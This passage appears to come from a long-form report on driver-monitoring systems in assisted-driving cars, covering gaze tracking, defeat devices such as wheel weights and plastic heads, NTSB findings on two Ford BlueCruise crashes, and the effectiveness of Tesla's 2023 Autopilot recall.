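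China's Supreme People's Court made this a guiding case in February 2026 so that other courts would judge similar cases consistently. Xinhua's *China's top court clarifies driver liability in cases involving assisted driving tech* (2026) reports the court's holding that a driver who uses an illegally installed accessory to evade monitoring remains fully responsible, even outside the driver's seat. Because Wang was drunk and his car ended up blocking a road, the case leaves it less clear what punishment a sober driver would face for using a weight on an uneventful journey.

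California lawmakers have also tried to remove the excuse that the car was driving. A bill before the state senate in June 2026 would make clear that drink-driving laws apply to people using Level 2 systems. The California Senate Committee on Public Safety's analysis, *AB 2502* (2026), cites a Tesla driver who passed out on San Francisco's Bay Bridge in 2018 and told police that the car was on Autopilot. The bill would cover an intoxicated driver who relied on a wheel weight, although it does not deal with the devices themselves.

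Police seldom learn about a weight until something goes wrong, which weakens criminal penalties. Passers-by found Wang only after his car had stopped in the road. A car's own lockout or suspension can come much sooner, but it depends on the same imperfect detection that produces false accusations.

Removing the motive works best for drivers who are annoyed by false prompts. A camera that confirms they are watching the road can spare them most requests to touch the wheel, as the amended Regulation 171 now allows on motorways. For drivers who defeat the prompts because they trust the automation, the remedy is plainer marketing. In April 2025, China's industry ministry told carmakers not to exaggerate, and minutes that circulated on social media listed "autonomous" and "hands-free" among the terms to avoid, according to Li. Caixin's *China Sets Safety Requirements for Assisted Driving* (2026)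 reports that the country's new safety standard for driver assistance, which takes effect in January 2027, also includes rules on user training.

These changes should come first, because they help honest drivers and do not require anyone to prove cheating. But as they make weights rarer, detections become harder to interpret. If the share of drivers with weights fell from 1% to 0.2%, the software in the earlier example would flag 18 drivers with weights and about 100 without them out of every 10,000 drivers, so roughly 85% of its flags would be wrong. A maker would then have a greater need for a second signal before punishing anyone.

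A wheel weight is useless once the car stops checking for hands, but drivers who want to sleep or use a phone will still have a reason to cheat. Some have already begun to put figurines in front of the camera.

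## Replacing wheel torque with a camera

A driver-facing camera measures something closer to attention than a torque sensor does. A driver who reads a phone with one hand on the wheel passes a torque check, but a camera can detect that the driver is looking down. Gaze is still a proxy for attention, and drivers in two fatal crashes in 2024 passed the gaze check without watching the road.

### From a face to a warning

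Driver-monitoring cameras usually sit on the steering column or near the rear-view mirror, and many use infrared lamps to work at night. In each frame, the software finds the face and marks points on it, such as the corners of the eyes and the tip of the nose. The spacing of those points changes as the head turns, so the software can calculate which way it is facing. The software then locates the pupils and combines their position with the head's angle to estimate where the driver is looking. The gap between the eyelids shows whether the eyes are open. A blink lasts a few tenths of a second, so a much longer closure suggests drowsiness.

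These estimates are imprecise. If the driver's eyes are 70 centimetres from the dashboard, an error of 5 degrees moves the estimated point of gaze by about 6 centimetres, enough to confuse the top of the dashboard with the bottom of the windscreen. Makers therefore divide the cabin into zones. According to NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), the zones in the 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E include the windscreen, the central touchscreen, the instrument display, the side windows and the footwells, and only looking at the windscreen counts as attentive.

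The Mach-E warns a driver who has looked away from the windscreen for five seconds. If the driver is looking at the instrument display, the car shows a silent message, then chimes three seconds later. If the driver is looking anywhere else, the message and chime come together. If the driver still does not look up, the car adds a continuous sound and a vibration, and finally brakes to about 6 mph or to a complete stop.

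The rule for resetting the timer matters as much as the five-second limit. In the Mach-E, a 0.2-second glance at the road can reset the timer. A driver could look away for 4.9 seconds, glance up for 0.2 and repeat this indefinitely, spending 96% of the time looking elsewhere without getting an alert.

Euro NCAP sets stricter conditions for its top safety ratings. The car must warn a driver who looks away for three seconds, or whose shorter glances away add up to ten seconds within a 30-second period. The count resets only when the driver looks at the road for two seconds. A driver who alternated 2.9 seconds looking away with two seconds looking at the road would never trigger either warning, despite looking away 59% of the time.

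No timer of this kind can detect a driver who looks at the road while thinking about something else, because the driver's eyes are open and pointed in the right direction. People absorbed in thought tend to scan less, and the amended Regulation 171 requires a request when a hands-free driver's gaze stays completely still for a long time. This rule catches only an extreme case, and it would also miss the drivers in the Volvo test who watched the obstacle and waited for the car to brake.

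### From Super Cruise to Tesla's cabin camera

General Motors introduced Super Cruise, its first hands-free system, in 2017 on the Cadillac CT6, for use only on divided highways that the company had mapped in detail. Because drivers could take their hands off the wheel, GM could not use torque as its routine check. Instead, an infrared camera on the steering column tracked the driver's head, and a light bar on the wheel rim changed colour when the driver had to look up or take over. Despite the camera, Super Cruise scored poorly on driver monitoring in the 2024 IIHS ratings.

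Tesla first used wheel torque to monitor drivers. The Model 3 had a camera above the mirror from the start of production in 2017, but Tesla did not use it for monitoring until May 2021. Teslarati reported the change after the owner of a new Model Y listed the cabin camera among his car's features. Camera monitoring coverage was uneven at first, as Consumer Reports' 2022 test of Autopilot showed.

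In 2024, starting with version 12.4 of FSD (Supervised), Tesla made the camera the main check on driver attention. The car no longer required torque on the wheel as long as the camera had a clear view of the driver's eyes. The hands-on prompt returned when something blocked the view or the cabin was too dark. The change spared attentive drivers many needless prompts, but it also meant that on most journeys a driver trying to cheat had to fool only the camera, instead of both the camera and the torque sensor.

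Tesla has since made the camera more sensitive, while its chief executive has talked of relaxing the rules. In December 2025, Musk wrote on X that the current version of FSD would let drivers text, depending on surrounding traffic, although almost every US state bans texting at the wheel. Six months later, an update let the camera detect more precisely where the driver is looking, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Rolls Out Smarter Driver Monitoring With FSD Update in 2026.14.6.7* (2026).

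In September 2026, Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* reported that Tesla still requires "fully attentive" drivers with their hands on the wheel, though many owners say the car lets them take their hands off for extended periods. These drivers learn the rule from what the car enforces, which is mostly where they look.

### Two crashes with a camera watching

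Ford's BlueCruise has a hands-free mode for approved highways, in which only a camera monitors the driver. Its other mode also checks torque on the steering wheel. The NTSB investigated two crashes, eight days apart, in which a 2022 Mach-E in hands-free mode hit a stationary car at night.

| | San Antonio, 24 February 2024 | Philadelphia, 3 March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed and limit | 74.7 mph in a 70 mph zone | 72.4 mph in a 45 mph zone |
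| Alerts to look at the road | 29 s and 8 s before impact | 26 s before impact |
| Recorded gaze, last 5 s | Touchscreen for 4 s, road for 1 s | Windscreen throughout |
| Software's assessment | Attentive, medium to high confidence | Attentive, high confidence |
| Braking or steering before impact | None | None |
| People killed | 1 | 2 |

The San Antonio driver was following directions to a charging station on the touchscreen. In the five seconds before he hit a stationary Honda CR-V in the centre lane, he looked at the screen three times, for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds. After each look he turned back to the road, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. The road was straight and lit, and the Honda had been in his line of sight for about 12 seconds. A driver ahead of him had seen it and changed lanes.

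He later told Ford that he was definitely paying attention. Police found no sign that he was drunk, and the NTSB concluded that he understood how BlueCruise worked. None of his last three looks at the screen exceeded two seconds, the longest glance NHTSA recommends for in-car devices. But his looks at the road were too short for him to notice that the Honda was not moving, and each one still reset the timer.

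In Philadelphia, a 23-year-old woman driving a Mach-E through a work zone at 3:16 a.m. hit a Hyundai Elantra, whose driver had stopped in the left lane to help the driver of a disabled Toyota Prius. Both men died. The Mach-E's camera recorded her as looking ahead throughout the last five seconds before the impact, but a still image from two seconds before it shows her holding a dark rectangular object at the top of the steering wheel, with her thumb wrapped around it.

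NTSB investigators tested whether the camera system could distinguish a driver looking at a phone in that position from one looking at the road. They seated a volunteer in another Mach-E in the same posture as the driver and had him look at a phone held on top of the wheel, first upright and then sideways. The software classified his gaze as "Front Windshield" every time. The camera sits on the steering column and faces the driver, so anything between the top of the wheel and the windscreen is outside its view.

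The test shows that she could have used a phone without triggering an alert, but it is less certain that she was using one. Her phone records show no call or message at the time of the crash, and investigators never had access to the phone to check other apps. Her forearms appeared to be resting on the wheel, so a sensor that detects touch might not have triggered an alert either.

### Alcohol on both sides

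From a hospital sample taken about three and a half hours after the crash, the NTSB estimated that the Philadelphia driver's blood alcohol had been between 0.14 and 0.19 grams per decilitre, roughly twice Pennsylvania's legal limit of 0.08. A later test also found THC, the main psychoactive compound in cannabis. In San Antonio, the driver of the stationary Honda was the one who had been drinking. His blood alcohol was above 0.3, high enough to make some people lose consciousness, which may be why he had stopped in the lane.

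The Philadelphia crash is therefore weak evidence about camera monitoring alone. Alcohol may have kept the driver from looking up from her phone, and might have made her react too late even without it. Her speed also left her less time to react. She would have had nearly eight seconds of clear sight at 45 mph, but had about five at the speed she was driving, and a car that swerved out of the lane in front of her probably shortened that further.

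Ford designed the camera system to recognise distraction, not impairment. A separate feature detects drowsiness from how the driver steers, so it cannot work while the car is steering itself. The NTSB repeated an earlier recommendation that all new cars be able to detect alcohol impairment and prevent or limit driving, and noted that NHTSA had missed the legal deadline for a rule on the subject.

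### What the NTSB asked for, and what Ford told it

The NTSB concluded that both drivers had relied too much on the automation. It attributed the San Antonio crash to distraction, probably by the navigation display, and the Philadelphia crash to alcohol and distraction, probably by a phone. It faulted Ford for letting brief glances reset the timer, and for using monitoring that could not distinguish a driver looking at the road from one looking at an object in front of it.

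It recommended that Ford's new cars warn drivers when short distractions add up, distinguish a look at the road from a look at a phone in the same direction, and time alerts to minimize how long drivers look away from the road. It asked NHTSA to require the same of every new Level 2 car. It also wanted BlueCruise to keep automatic emergency braking switched on and to limit speeding. These recommendations are not binding.

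Ford explained to investigators why the cars had not braked. Above 65 mph, the adaptive cruise control is designed to ignore objects it has never detected moving, because the software can mistake a sign or an overpass for a stopped car and brake unnecessarily. Emergency braking requires a high level of confidence from the camera and radar together, and Ford said it did not expect the current generation of such systems to reach that level for a stationary car at night and at highway speed. The company said its way of weighing false alarms was consistent with the industry's.

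That is a fair account of a hard engineering problem, and it strengthens the case for better monitoring. If the car cannot be expected to stop for a stationary vehicle at 70 mph, the driver is the only safeguard against hitting one. The owner's manual did not state the 65 mph restriction, so even a conscientious driver would not have learned it there.

It is less clear that the stricter European rules would have saved anyone in San Antonio. A three-second limit would have triggered each of the driver's two alerts at least two seconds earlier. The accumulated limit calls for a warning at ten seconds. The long glance that set off the second alert lasted at least five seconds and perhaps eight, and the driver looked at the screen for four seconds just before the crash. If the long glance counted toward the limit, the two add up to nine to 12 seconds. On those glances alone, the warning would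 have come about 2.6 seconds before impact at the earliest, and possibly not at all.

He had already answered two alerts in half a minute and gone back to the screen both times. The car would have had a better chance of stopping him if it had treated the second alert as a sign of a pattern and required a longer look at the road before clearing the warning. The Euro NCAP requirement relevant to the Philadelphia case is that the car detect a phone held high on the steering wheel.

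The NTSB still considered Ford's combination of camera and torque sensor better than a torque sensor alone. Without the camera, the San Antonio driver would have received no alerts about where he was looking, and investigators would have had no record of it.

### Plastic heads

Camera monitoring has its own defeat devices. Wired first reported that Chinese shopping sites sell miniature heads, some with the faces of celebrities, that show a Tesla's cabin camera a face that never looks away. According to newmobility.news' *Chinese Tesla drivers defeat safety camera with fake $30 plastic heads* (2026), which retells the story, Tesla made its monitoring stricter in China in 2025, and some drivers responded by covering the camera. Tesla then warned that it would disable driver assistance if anything blocked the lens, and the heads went on sale. The most elaborate product is a small screen that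 plays a video of a person blinking.

Reported prices for the heads range from $10 to $50. Sellers call them travel companions or dashboard decorations, according to Electrek's *Tesla’s self-driving safeguards fooled by $30 doll heads* (2026), much as earlier sellers passed off wheel weights as phone mounts. Some have gone to buyers in the United States, Canada and South Korea.

How well these devices work is uncertain. The evidence consists of owners' videos, customer reviews and sellers' claims. Electrek cites one owner who reportedly drove for 30 minutes without an alert while eating sunflower seeds and filming. Nobody has published a controlled test like the one Consumer Reports ran on wheel weights, and a software update could change the result.

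As of 17 June, newmobility.news had seen no answer from Tesla. The update with better gaze tracking had begun to reach cars two weeks earlier, so it was probably not a response to the publicity. Li (2026), in *National Standard for Combined Driver Assistance Systems Released*, reports that China's industry ministry announced the country's new mandatory standard on 2 July, though work on it had begun before the heads made news. According to Gasgoo, the draft required cars to check continuously for hands off the wheel and eyes off the road, with graded warnings for each.

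Checking both wheel torque and the driver's face makes cheating harder, because a plastic head or a wheel weight can defeat only one of the two checks. A driver can buy both devices, but the car can compare the two signals for contradictions, such as a face that stays motionless while a hand moves the wheel. Electrek suggests comparing the face with the position of the body and testing whether it belongs to a live person. The simplest such test is to require a response, as a railway vigilance button does. The car could display a message at an unpredictable moment and check that the driver's eyes move to it and back. This would take an honest driver's attention off the road for a second, so it makes sense only when the car has already detected something suspicious.

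### Drivers asleep on video

Some drivers seem to get past the camera without a device. NBC News found 43 videos that appear to show people asleep in the driver's seats of moving Teslas, 17 of them from 2026. On 9 September, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois Democrat, cited the count in a letter to Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy, whose department includes NHTSA.

Electrek's *Congressman presses DOT on Tesla FSD after 43 sleeping-driver videos* lists the five questions in Krishnamoorthi's letter, which he wanted answered by 30 September. He asked whether NHTSA knew of the videos and saw a systemic problem, whether it had contacted Tesla, what data it had on inattention in crashes since the start of 2024, how effective it considered the cabin camera, and what findings would lead to a recall. Claims Journal adds that he asked whether NHTSA had evaluated the safeguards when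 the camera was obstructed or when drivers used sunglasses or hats to interfere with it. Tesla, the Department of Transportation and NHTSA did not immediately comment.

In the letter, Krishnamoorthi also objects to a message that Teslas display to tired drivers: "Drowsiness detected. Stay focused with FSD." He argues that it encourages people to use the system when they are least able to supervise it. Tesla could use the message to tell drivers to stop and rest, but instead offers the automation as a remedy. Still, a drowsy driver who is going to carry on regardless may well be safer with the car keeping its lane.

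The videos show that the monitoring can fail, or at least respond slowly, but not how often. People film and post clips that look alarming or get attention, and the number of subscribers grew by two thirds in a year, so more videos would appear even if each driver behaved as before. A short clip also doesn't show whether the automation was on or whether the car woke the driver a moment later. Some of the videos may be staged. When an earlier video showed a driver apparently asleep on a Massachusetts highway, a Tesla spokesperson told CBS News that such videos "appear to be dangerous pranks or hoaxes". It seems unlikely that all 43 are hoaxes, but a maker with a camera in every car could settle the matter by checking its own records of eye closure.

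### Fewer prompts, better monitoring or neither

Tesla and Musk hold that the car should demand less of its driver as the automation improves. Musk told investors in 2025 that some drivers switched the system off to text without a warning, then switched it on again. If that is common, a strict check leads some drivers to text while steering without the system's help.

A simple calculation also favours Tesla. The number of uncorrected dangerous failures is the number of dangerous failures multiplied by the share that drivers miss. If drivers used to miss more than 4% of them, the 25-fold improvement that Tesla claims for version 15 of FSD would leave fewer uncorrected failures than before, even if drivers now missed every one.

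This is a good argument for better automation, but it doesn't by itself justify weaker monitoring. Whatever the failure rate, a driver who catches half of the failures is better than one who catches none. The argument for relaxing the check depends on the other claim, that strictness drives people to something worse, and Tesla has not published data on how often that happens. Tesla has also left responsibility with the driver, though it could accept liability if it thought the driver's attention no longer mattered.

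The NTSB, IIHS and Consumer Reports want stronger monitoring, arguing that the weaknesses are known and carmakers can fix them. Tesla's cars, for instance, already had the seat sensor that would have prevented Consumer Reports' empty-seat demonstration. IIHS gives its best ratings only to systems that monitor both the driver's gaze and hands. The NTSB points out that Europe already tests for accumulated glances and phone use, so carmakers cannot claim that the technology is immature. The agency also notes that IIHS and Consumer Reports had both rated BlueCruise well compared with its rivals, so a good relative rating evidently did not rule out the two crashes.

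The weakness in this position is that a driver can watch the road and still fail to act. Better gaze tracking would not have flagged the drivers in the Volvo test who hit the obstacle while looking at it. The NTSB partly concedes this. It describes monitoring as only one approach, and considers it better to design the automation so that drivers stay involved. One way is to let the driver steer within the lane without switching the system off, and to centre the car a little less precisely so that the driver notices the system's imperfections. That works only if the driver's hands are on the wheel, but makers are selling hands-free systems.

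Others doubt that any monitoring can make a human a reliable supervisor. A camera does not resolve Bainbridge's objection that people are poor at watching for rare failures, or the European Transport Safety Council's objection that an eye tracker cannot detect thought. In 2013 Google let employees try a highway system that they were supposed to supervise, and recorded them napping, putting on makeup and using their phones. John Krafcik, then head of Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, said in 2017 that this was why the company had given up on such systems and turned to building cars that need no supervising driver.

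Google's experience came from a small group of its own staff, with none of the monitoring that cars have now. The doubters are probably right that no check will make supervision dependable. But millions of people already drive these cars, and a check that shortens half of the lapses is worth having. The doubters' argument is strongest against treating a passed check as proof of safety, and against automation whose known failures only an alert human can prevent.

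### The missing crash rates

Crash rates by type of monitoring would do much to settle the disagreement, but nobody outside the companies can calculate them. Since 2021, NHTSA has required makers to report certain crashes that happen with a Level 2 system in use, but it publishes the crashes without the number of miles driven on each system. The NTSB asked NHTSA to collect those miles in 2017. In 2026 the NTSB judged NHTSA's response unacceptable, closed the recommendation, and replaced it with one about what cars should record, which does not mention miles.

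The counts are also incomplete. Ford reported 35 crashes between July 2021 and December 2025, and had learned of at least 16 of them from drivers or their representatives. It learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from the driver's post on an owners' forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later when the NTSB called. Ford's cars sent data to the company, but the data didn't include whether an airbag had deployed. A maker whose cars report every airbag deployment will appear to have more crashes than one that relies on customer complaints.

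Even complete rates would not separate the effect of monitoring from the other differences between a Ford and a Tesla, such as the roads where the system can be used and the people who buy the car. A single maker could run a fairer comparison by using a software update to assign two versions of the check to its cars at random.

The size of such a trial depends on which outcome it measures. Suppose a stronger check prevents 20% of crashes serious enough to set off an airbag. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the trial would need about 350 such crashes in the group with the weaker check and 280 in the other. If one happens every two million miles, each group would have to drive about 700 million miles. Tesla's 1.74 million subscribers would cover the total in less than two months if each drove 500 miles a month on FSD. A trial that measured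 deaths instead, at one per 100 million miles, would take nearly seven years.

The three positions predict different results. If Musk is right, drivers with the stricter check will crash at least as often, because they will turn the automation off to use their phones. The trial would therefore have to count all the miles they drive, including those they steer themselves. The NTSB and the doubters would both expect these drivers to look at the road more, but the NTSB would expect them to crash less often and the doubters would expect no change in crashes.

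## Correcting cars already sold: the 2023 recall and the test of its remedy

In December 2023, Tesla began to change how Autosteer checks on drivers in the two million US cars that had it. The repair was a software update that required no workshop visit, and it eventually reached nearly all of the cars. NHTSA had gathered good evidence that the old check was too weak. It has been much harder to find out whether the new one makes drivers more attentive, and three years later there is still no public answer.

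### From eleven crashes to an engineering analysis

NHTSA opened its inquiry in August 2021 because Teslas on Autopilot kept hitting emergency vehicles stopped at earlier accidents. NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2021) lists eleven such crashes, which injured 17 people and killed one, among an estimated 765,000 cars.

In June 2022, the agency upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, EA22-002, in which it tests vehicles and studies the suspected defect in depth. By then it had dropped one of the original crashes and added six, including some with road-maintenance trucks. In the resulting set of 16, the scene would have been visible to the driver for an average of eight seconds before impact, according to NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022). On average, Autopilot stopped controlling the car less than a second before impact, too late to warn the driver.

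In the eleven crashes with more detailed data, no driver took evasive action between five and two seconds before the collision, yet every car had registered hands on the wheel. Nine of the cars gave no attention prompt until the last minute before the collision, and four gave none at all during the final period of Autopilot use. The NTSB had already found in the Williston crash that a driver could satisfy the check and still fail to see a truck, and NHTSA now had a group of crashes with the same pattern.

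The agency also examined a wider set of 106 crashes. In about half, the driver did not intervene or did so ineffectively. Detailed logs existed for 43 of them, and in 37 the car registered hands on the wheel in the last second. That figure is weaker evidence of attentive driving than it looks, because a driver who sees the danger only at the last moment will grab the wheel.

Tesla has always maintained that the driver is responsible. NHTSA answered that a car may still be defective even if the driver misused it, particularly when the maker could have foreseen the misuse. On that view, the maker has to consider what people will do with a car that steers itself for forty minutes, as well as telling them in the manual to pay attention.

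### How NHTSA sorted 956 crashes

By the end of August 2023, NHTSA had reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly on at the time or shortly before. Investigators studied video, event recorder data and the cars' logs for the 446 crashes from early 2018 to August 2022. For the 510 from the following year, they relied mainly on Tesla's descriptions and had video and logs for only some. The table combines the two groups, using the counts in NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024).

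| Category | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path | 211 | 13 |
| Tesla lost grip on a slippery road | 145 | 0 |
| Driver cancelled Autosteer by accident | 111 | 0 |
| Another vehicle at fault | 165 | 4 |
| Too little data to judge | 131 | 4 |
| Autopilot not fully on, or unrelated | 81 | 7 |
| FSD Beta in use | 75 | 1 |
| Other | 37 | 0 |

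NHTSA based its conclusions on the 467 crashes in the first three rows. *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), the NHTSA summary that closed the case, describes the other 489 as crashes that lacked data, were another driver's fault, did not involve Autopilot or were otherwise unrelated. But the 489 include the 75 crashes with FSD Beta, an earlier name for FSD (Supervised), so Tesla's automation may have played a part in some of them.

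For 109 of the frontal crashes, investigators could measure how long the hazard had been in view. An attentive driver would have had at least five seconds to see it in 59 of these crashes, including at least ten seconds in 19, and less than two seconds in only eight.

In 82% of the 135 crashes with usable data, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all. Any sample of crashes will contain mostly late reactions, with or without automation, because drivers who brake in time usually avoid the crash. A more telling finding is that these drivers had met Tesla's criteria for engagement, yet many of them hit something they could have seen for at least five seconds.

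A driver can accidentally cancel Autosteer by turning the wheel hard enough. The cruise control keeps the car moving at speed, and a driver who doesn't notice the change thinks the car is still steering. NHTSA calls this mode confusion. In 43 of the 55 cases it studied in detail, the car crashed less than five seconds after Autosteer switched off.

NHTSA also compared Autopilot with other makers' Level 2 systems and called Tesla "an industry outlier" because it combined a weak check on drivers with automation that let them do very little. The other systems it tested allowed the driver to steer, then resumed lane centring on their own. The agency concluded that this mismatch left a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do.

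NHTSA based its finding on how avoidable the crashes were. It did not conclude that people crash more often with Autopilot than without it. Tesla automatically learns of few crashes in which no airbag or similar device goes off, and airbags deploy in only 18% of the crashes that US police record, so NHTSA declined to rely on a simple comparison of crash rates.

### What the recall changed

NHTSA presented its tentative conclusions to Tesla in meetings that began in October 2023. On 12 December, Tesla filed recall 23V-838, which covers 2,031,220 cars, and estimated that all of them had the defect. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023) describes the defect as Autosteer controls whose prominence and scope "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse". Tesla wrote that it decided on the recall to resolve the investigation, "while not concurring with the agency's analysis".

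NHTSA later wrote that its findings aligned with Tesla's conclusion. Both held that the controls may be too weak, but Tesla never accepted the reasoning about crashes that led NHTSA to that view. A company that disagrees with the regulator about the problem has less incentive to look for the most effective remedy.

The remedy has five parts, which NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) matches to the problems they address.

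| Change | Problem |
|---|---|
| Option to start Autopilot with one pull of the stalk, after which an accidental steering override cancels cruise control as well | Drivers don't notice that Autosteer has switched off |
| Stricter attention checks near traffic controls off the highway | Drivers use Autopilot on unsuitable roads |
| Closer monitoring just after Autopilot starts | Drivers stop paying attention immediately |
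| One-week suspension for repeated failures | Drivers stop paying attention during the trip |
| Larger warning text, higher on the screen, in Models 3 and Y | Drivers overlook the warnings |

The closer monitoring when Autopilot is first turned on might have helped in a crash like the one in Delray Beach, where Autopilot had been on for only ten seconds. None of the remedy's five parts deals directly with the 145 crashes on slippery roads or replaces steering torque with a better sign of attention. NHTSA later asked Tesla whether the remedy had changed the cabin camera's role.

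Many of the recalled cars had no cabin camera. According to Tesla's *Update Vehicle Firmware to Prevent Driver Misuse of Autosteer*, the update went first to cars with a cabin camera and one of the two newest Autopilot computers, Hardware 3.0 or 4.0. Cars with Hardware 3.0 but no camera had to wait, as did all cars with Hardware 1.0, 2.0 or 2.5. Tesla does not say how many cars were in each group. In cars without a camera, the update could change the timing of the torque check and the penalties for failing it, but the car still could not detect where the driver was looking.

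If the driver has chosen to start Autopilot with one pull, the cruise control switches off along with Autosteer. The car then slows noticeably, and the driver realises that it is no longer steering. But this also gives drivers a reason to avoid touching the wheel. Consumer Reports complained that a driver who steers around a pothole now loses the cruise control too, according to Jalopnik's *Tesla's Updated Autopilot Still Not Safe Enough, Consumer Reports Says*. IIHS's survey suggests that drivers keep their hands off the wheel more when steering interrupts the automation. Letting the driver steer and then resuming lane centring, as other makers do, would have avoided both problems.

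### The follow-up inquiry

On 25 April 2024, NHTSA closed the engineering analysis and opened a recall query, RQ24009, to examine whether the remedy was adequate. By then it had counted 20 crashes in cars with the update installed. Nine were frontal collisions, six involved a loss of grip and five followed an accidental cancellation of Autosteer. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists no injuries or deaths from these crashes.

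The 20 crashes show that the remedy did not eliminate any of the three types, but they don't show that it failed. NHTSA counted 216 crashes of these types in the year to August 2023, or 18 a month. In the four and a half months after the recall, the rate appears to have fallen by about three quarters, to between four and five a month. That comparison is also unreliable, because the 20 were a preliminary count, cars received the update gradually, and nobody outside Tesla knew how many miles they had driven on Autopilot. Tesla may also have reported some crashes late. In August 2025, NHTSA opened a separate investigation after finding that the company had submitted many crash reports months after they were due, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Tesla faces new federal probe into delayed accident reporting*.

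NHTSA's other reasons for doubt concerned the remedy itself. Owners of cars already on the road had to turn on the one-pull option in a menu, and could turn it off again, even while driving. When the agency's engineers covered the cabin camera, they found no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began. After releasing the closer monitoring at the start of a trip, Tesla also changed its sensitivity. NHTSA does not say whether the change made the monitoring stricter or looser, but a maker can easily weaken a software remedy after installing it.

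Tesla had issued other updates outside the recall, including one to reduce crashes on wet roads. NHTSA asked why these were not part of the remedy, since they seemed to address dangers it had already raised with Tesla.

It also asked Tesla for weekly counts of hands-on warnings, strikes and suspensions, with the miles driven on Autopilot before and after the update. An outsider would need these figures to begin judging the remedy, but Tesla requested confidentiality for its entire first response. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Information Request sent to Tesla* (2024) records that no public version exists. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for RQ24009-01* (2024) gave the company until 28 August 2024 to answer the remaining questions.

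NHTSA appears not to have closed the query by early December 2026, more than two and a half years after opening it. Its newer investigations of FSD, such as the one in *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), mainly concern how the system drives.

### Testing the updated cars

In the most informative public test, Mike Hanley drove one 2021 Model Y on the same route north from Chicago before and after the update, with his hands close to the wheel but not holding it. He reports in *How Does the Tesla Model Y's Autosteer System Operate Post-Recall?* that the first warning came after about two minutes both times. Autosteer locked him out after about five minutes with the old software and in roughly half that time with the new.

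Tesla had therefore shortened the escalation but not the gap before the first prompt. This helps a driver who has collapsed, because at 60 mph the car would travel about two and a half fewer miles before the lockout. It does nothing about a driver who has learned to nudge the wheel as soon as the message appears.

Hanley also found the new first warning harder to notice. It sits higher on the screen, as Tesla promised, but it is plain black text over the display, whereas the old message had a black oval behind it. A larger font does not necessarily make a warning easier to notice, and Tesla could have discovered this by testing the design on drivers.

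Testers agree that a driver could cover the camera, the better sensor, and keep using the automation, but they disagree about whether the car gave warnings. Consumer Reports found that Autopilot still worked on every type of road "without warning", Jalopnik reported. CleanTechnica's *Tesla Autopilot Controversy Continues After Software Update* (2023) describes a test in which Geoffrey Fowler of The Washington Post could also switch on Autosteer with the camera covered, but received more requests to hold the wheel. Tesla's later changes to the software may explain the difference, or the testers may have counted different things as warnings.

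### Two criticisms and Tesla's defence

In Transport Topics' *NHTSA Seeks Information From Tesla on Autopilot Fix*, Philip Koopman, the Carnegie Mellon researcher who blamed Musk's claims for drivers' overconfidence, says Tesla "tried to do the least possible remedy" that the regulator would accept. The tests give his view some support, since the first prompt came no sooner in Hanley's car and Autopilot still ran with the camera covered.

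In *U.S. investigators ask Tesla why there have been 20 crashes since carmaker* (Krisher, 2024), Missy Cummings, an engineering professor who has advised NHTSA, raises the more basic objection that monitoring cannot force a driver to pay attention. If she is right, even a much stricter remedy would have fallen short, and NHTSA should concentrate on where and how drivers may use the automation. Tesla's remedy made the checks stricter near traffic lights on ordinary roads but did not restrict Autosteer to the highways for which Tesla intends it.

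Tesla replied to The Washington Post's reporting in *The Bigger Picture on Autopilot Safety*, arguing that drivers agree to supervise the car, can take over at any time and already face both torque and camera monitoring. The company says its data strongly indicate that customers are much safer for having the choice to use Autopilot.

That data cannot settle the argument about the recall. NHTSA notes that Tesla's published rates usually give the miles driven per crash that sets off an airbag or similar device. People use Autopilot mostly on highways, which have fewer crashes per mile than city streets with or without Autopilot. Even if Autopilot makes driving safer, a stronger check on the driver could make it safer still. Tesla would have to compare Autopilot under the old and new checks.

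Independent researchers cannot make that comparison from public records. For example, a 2024 Model Y left Interstate 35 in Missouri, and its driver died. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot was on in I-35 crash that killed its driver*, reports that Tesla confirmed in a redacted filing that driver assistance was on.

### Completion and effect

Makers have to report how many recalled cars they have repaired. Tesla had updated 1,821,966 by the first report in spring 2024 and 2,007,492 by January 2026, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). The January figure is 98.8% of the recalled cars, leaving fewer than 24,000.

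The 98.8% completion rate shows that Tesla can deliver software, but not that the remedy is effective, because it depends on drivers changing what they do. A car counts as remedied even if its owner never turned on the one-pull option, has covered the camera, or uses a weight to answer every prompt. Completion is a better measure of effect in an airbag recall, because a new airbag works the same way whoever is driving.

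### How many crashes would settle it

Suppose cars on Autosteer have one relevant crash every five million miles, and the update prevents a fifth of these crashes. If the cars drive 500 million miles before the update and 500 million after it, the expected number of crashes falls from 100 to 80.

A difference of 20 crashes could easily be luck. If crashes happen independently, the standard error of the difference between two counts is the square root of their sum, which here is √180, or about 13. The difference would have to be about twice that, or 26, for chance to be an unlikely explanation. The table shows how the uncertainty shrinks with more driving.

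| Miles in each period | Crashes before | Crashes after | Change in crash rate, 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 20 | 16 | From a 59% fall to a 54% rise |
| 500 million | 100 | 80 | From a 40% fall to a 7% rise |
| 2 billion | 400 | 320 | From a 31% fall to a 7% fall |

The first row has about as many crashes as NHTSA's list of later crashes. With counts that small, a remedy that prevents a fifth of crashes is hard to distinguish from one that does nothing or makes matters worse. Only the counts in the last row are large enough to rule out no change.

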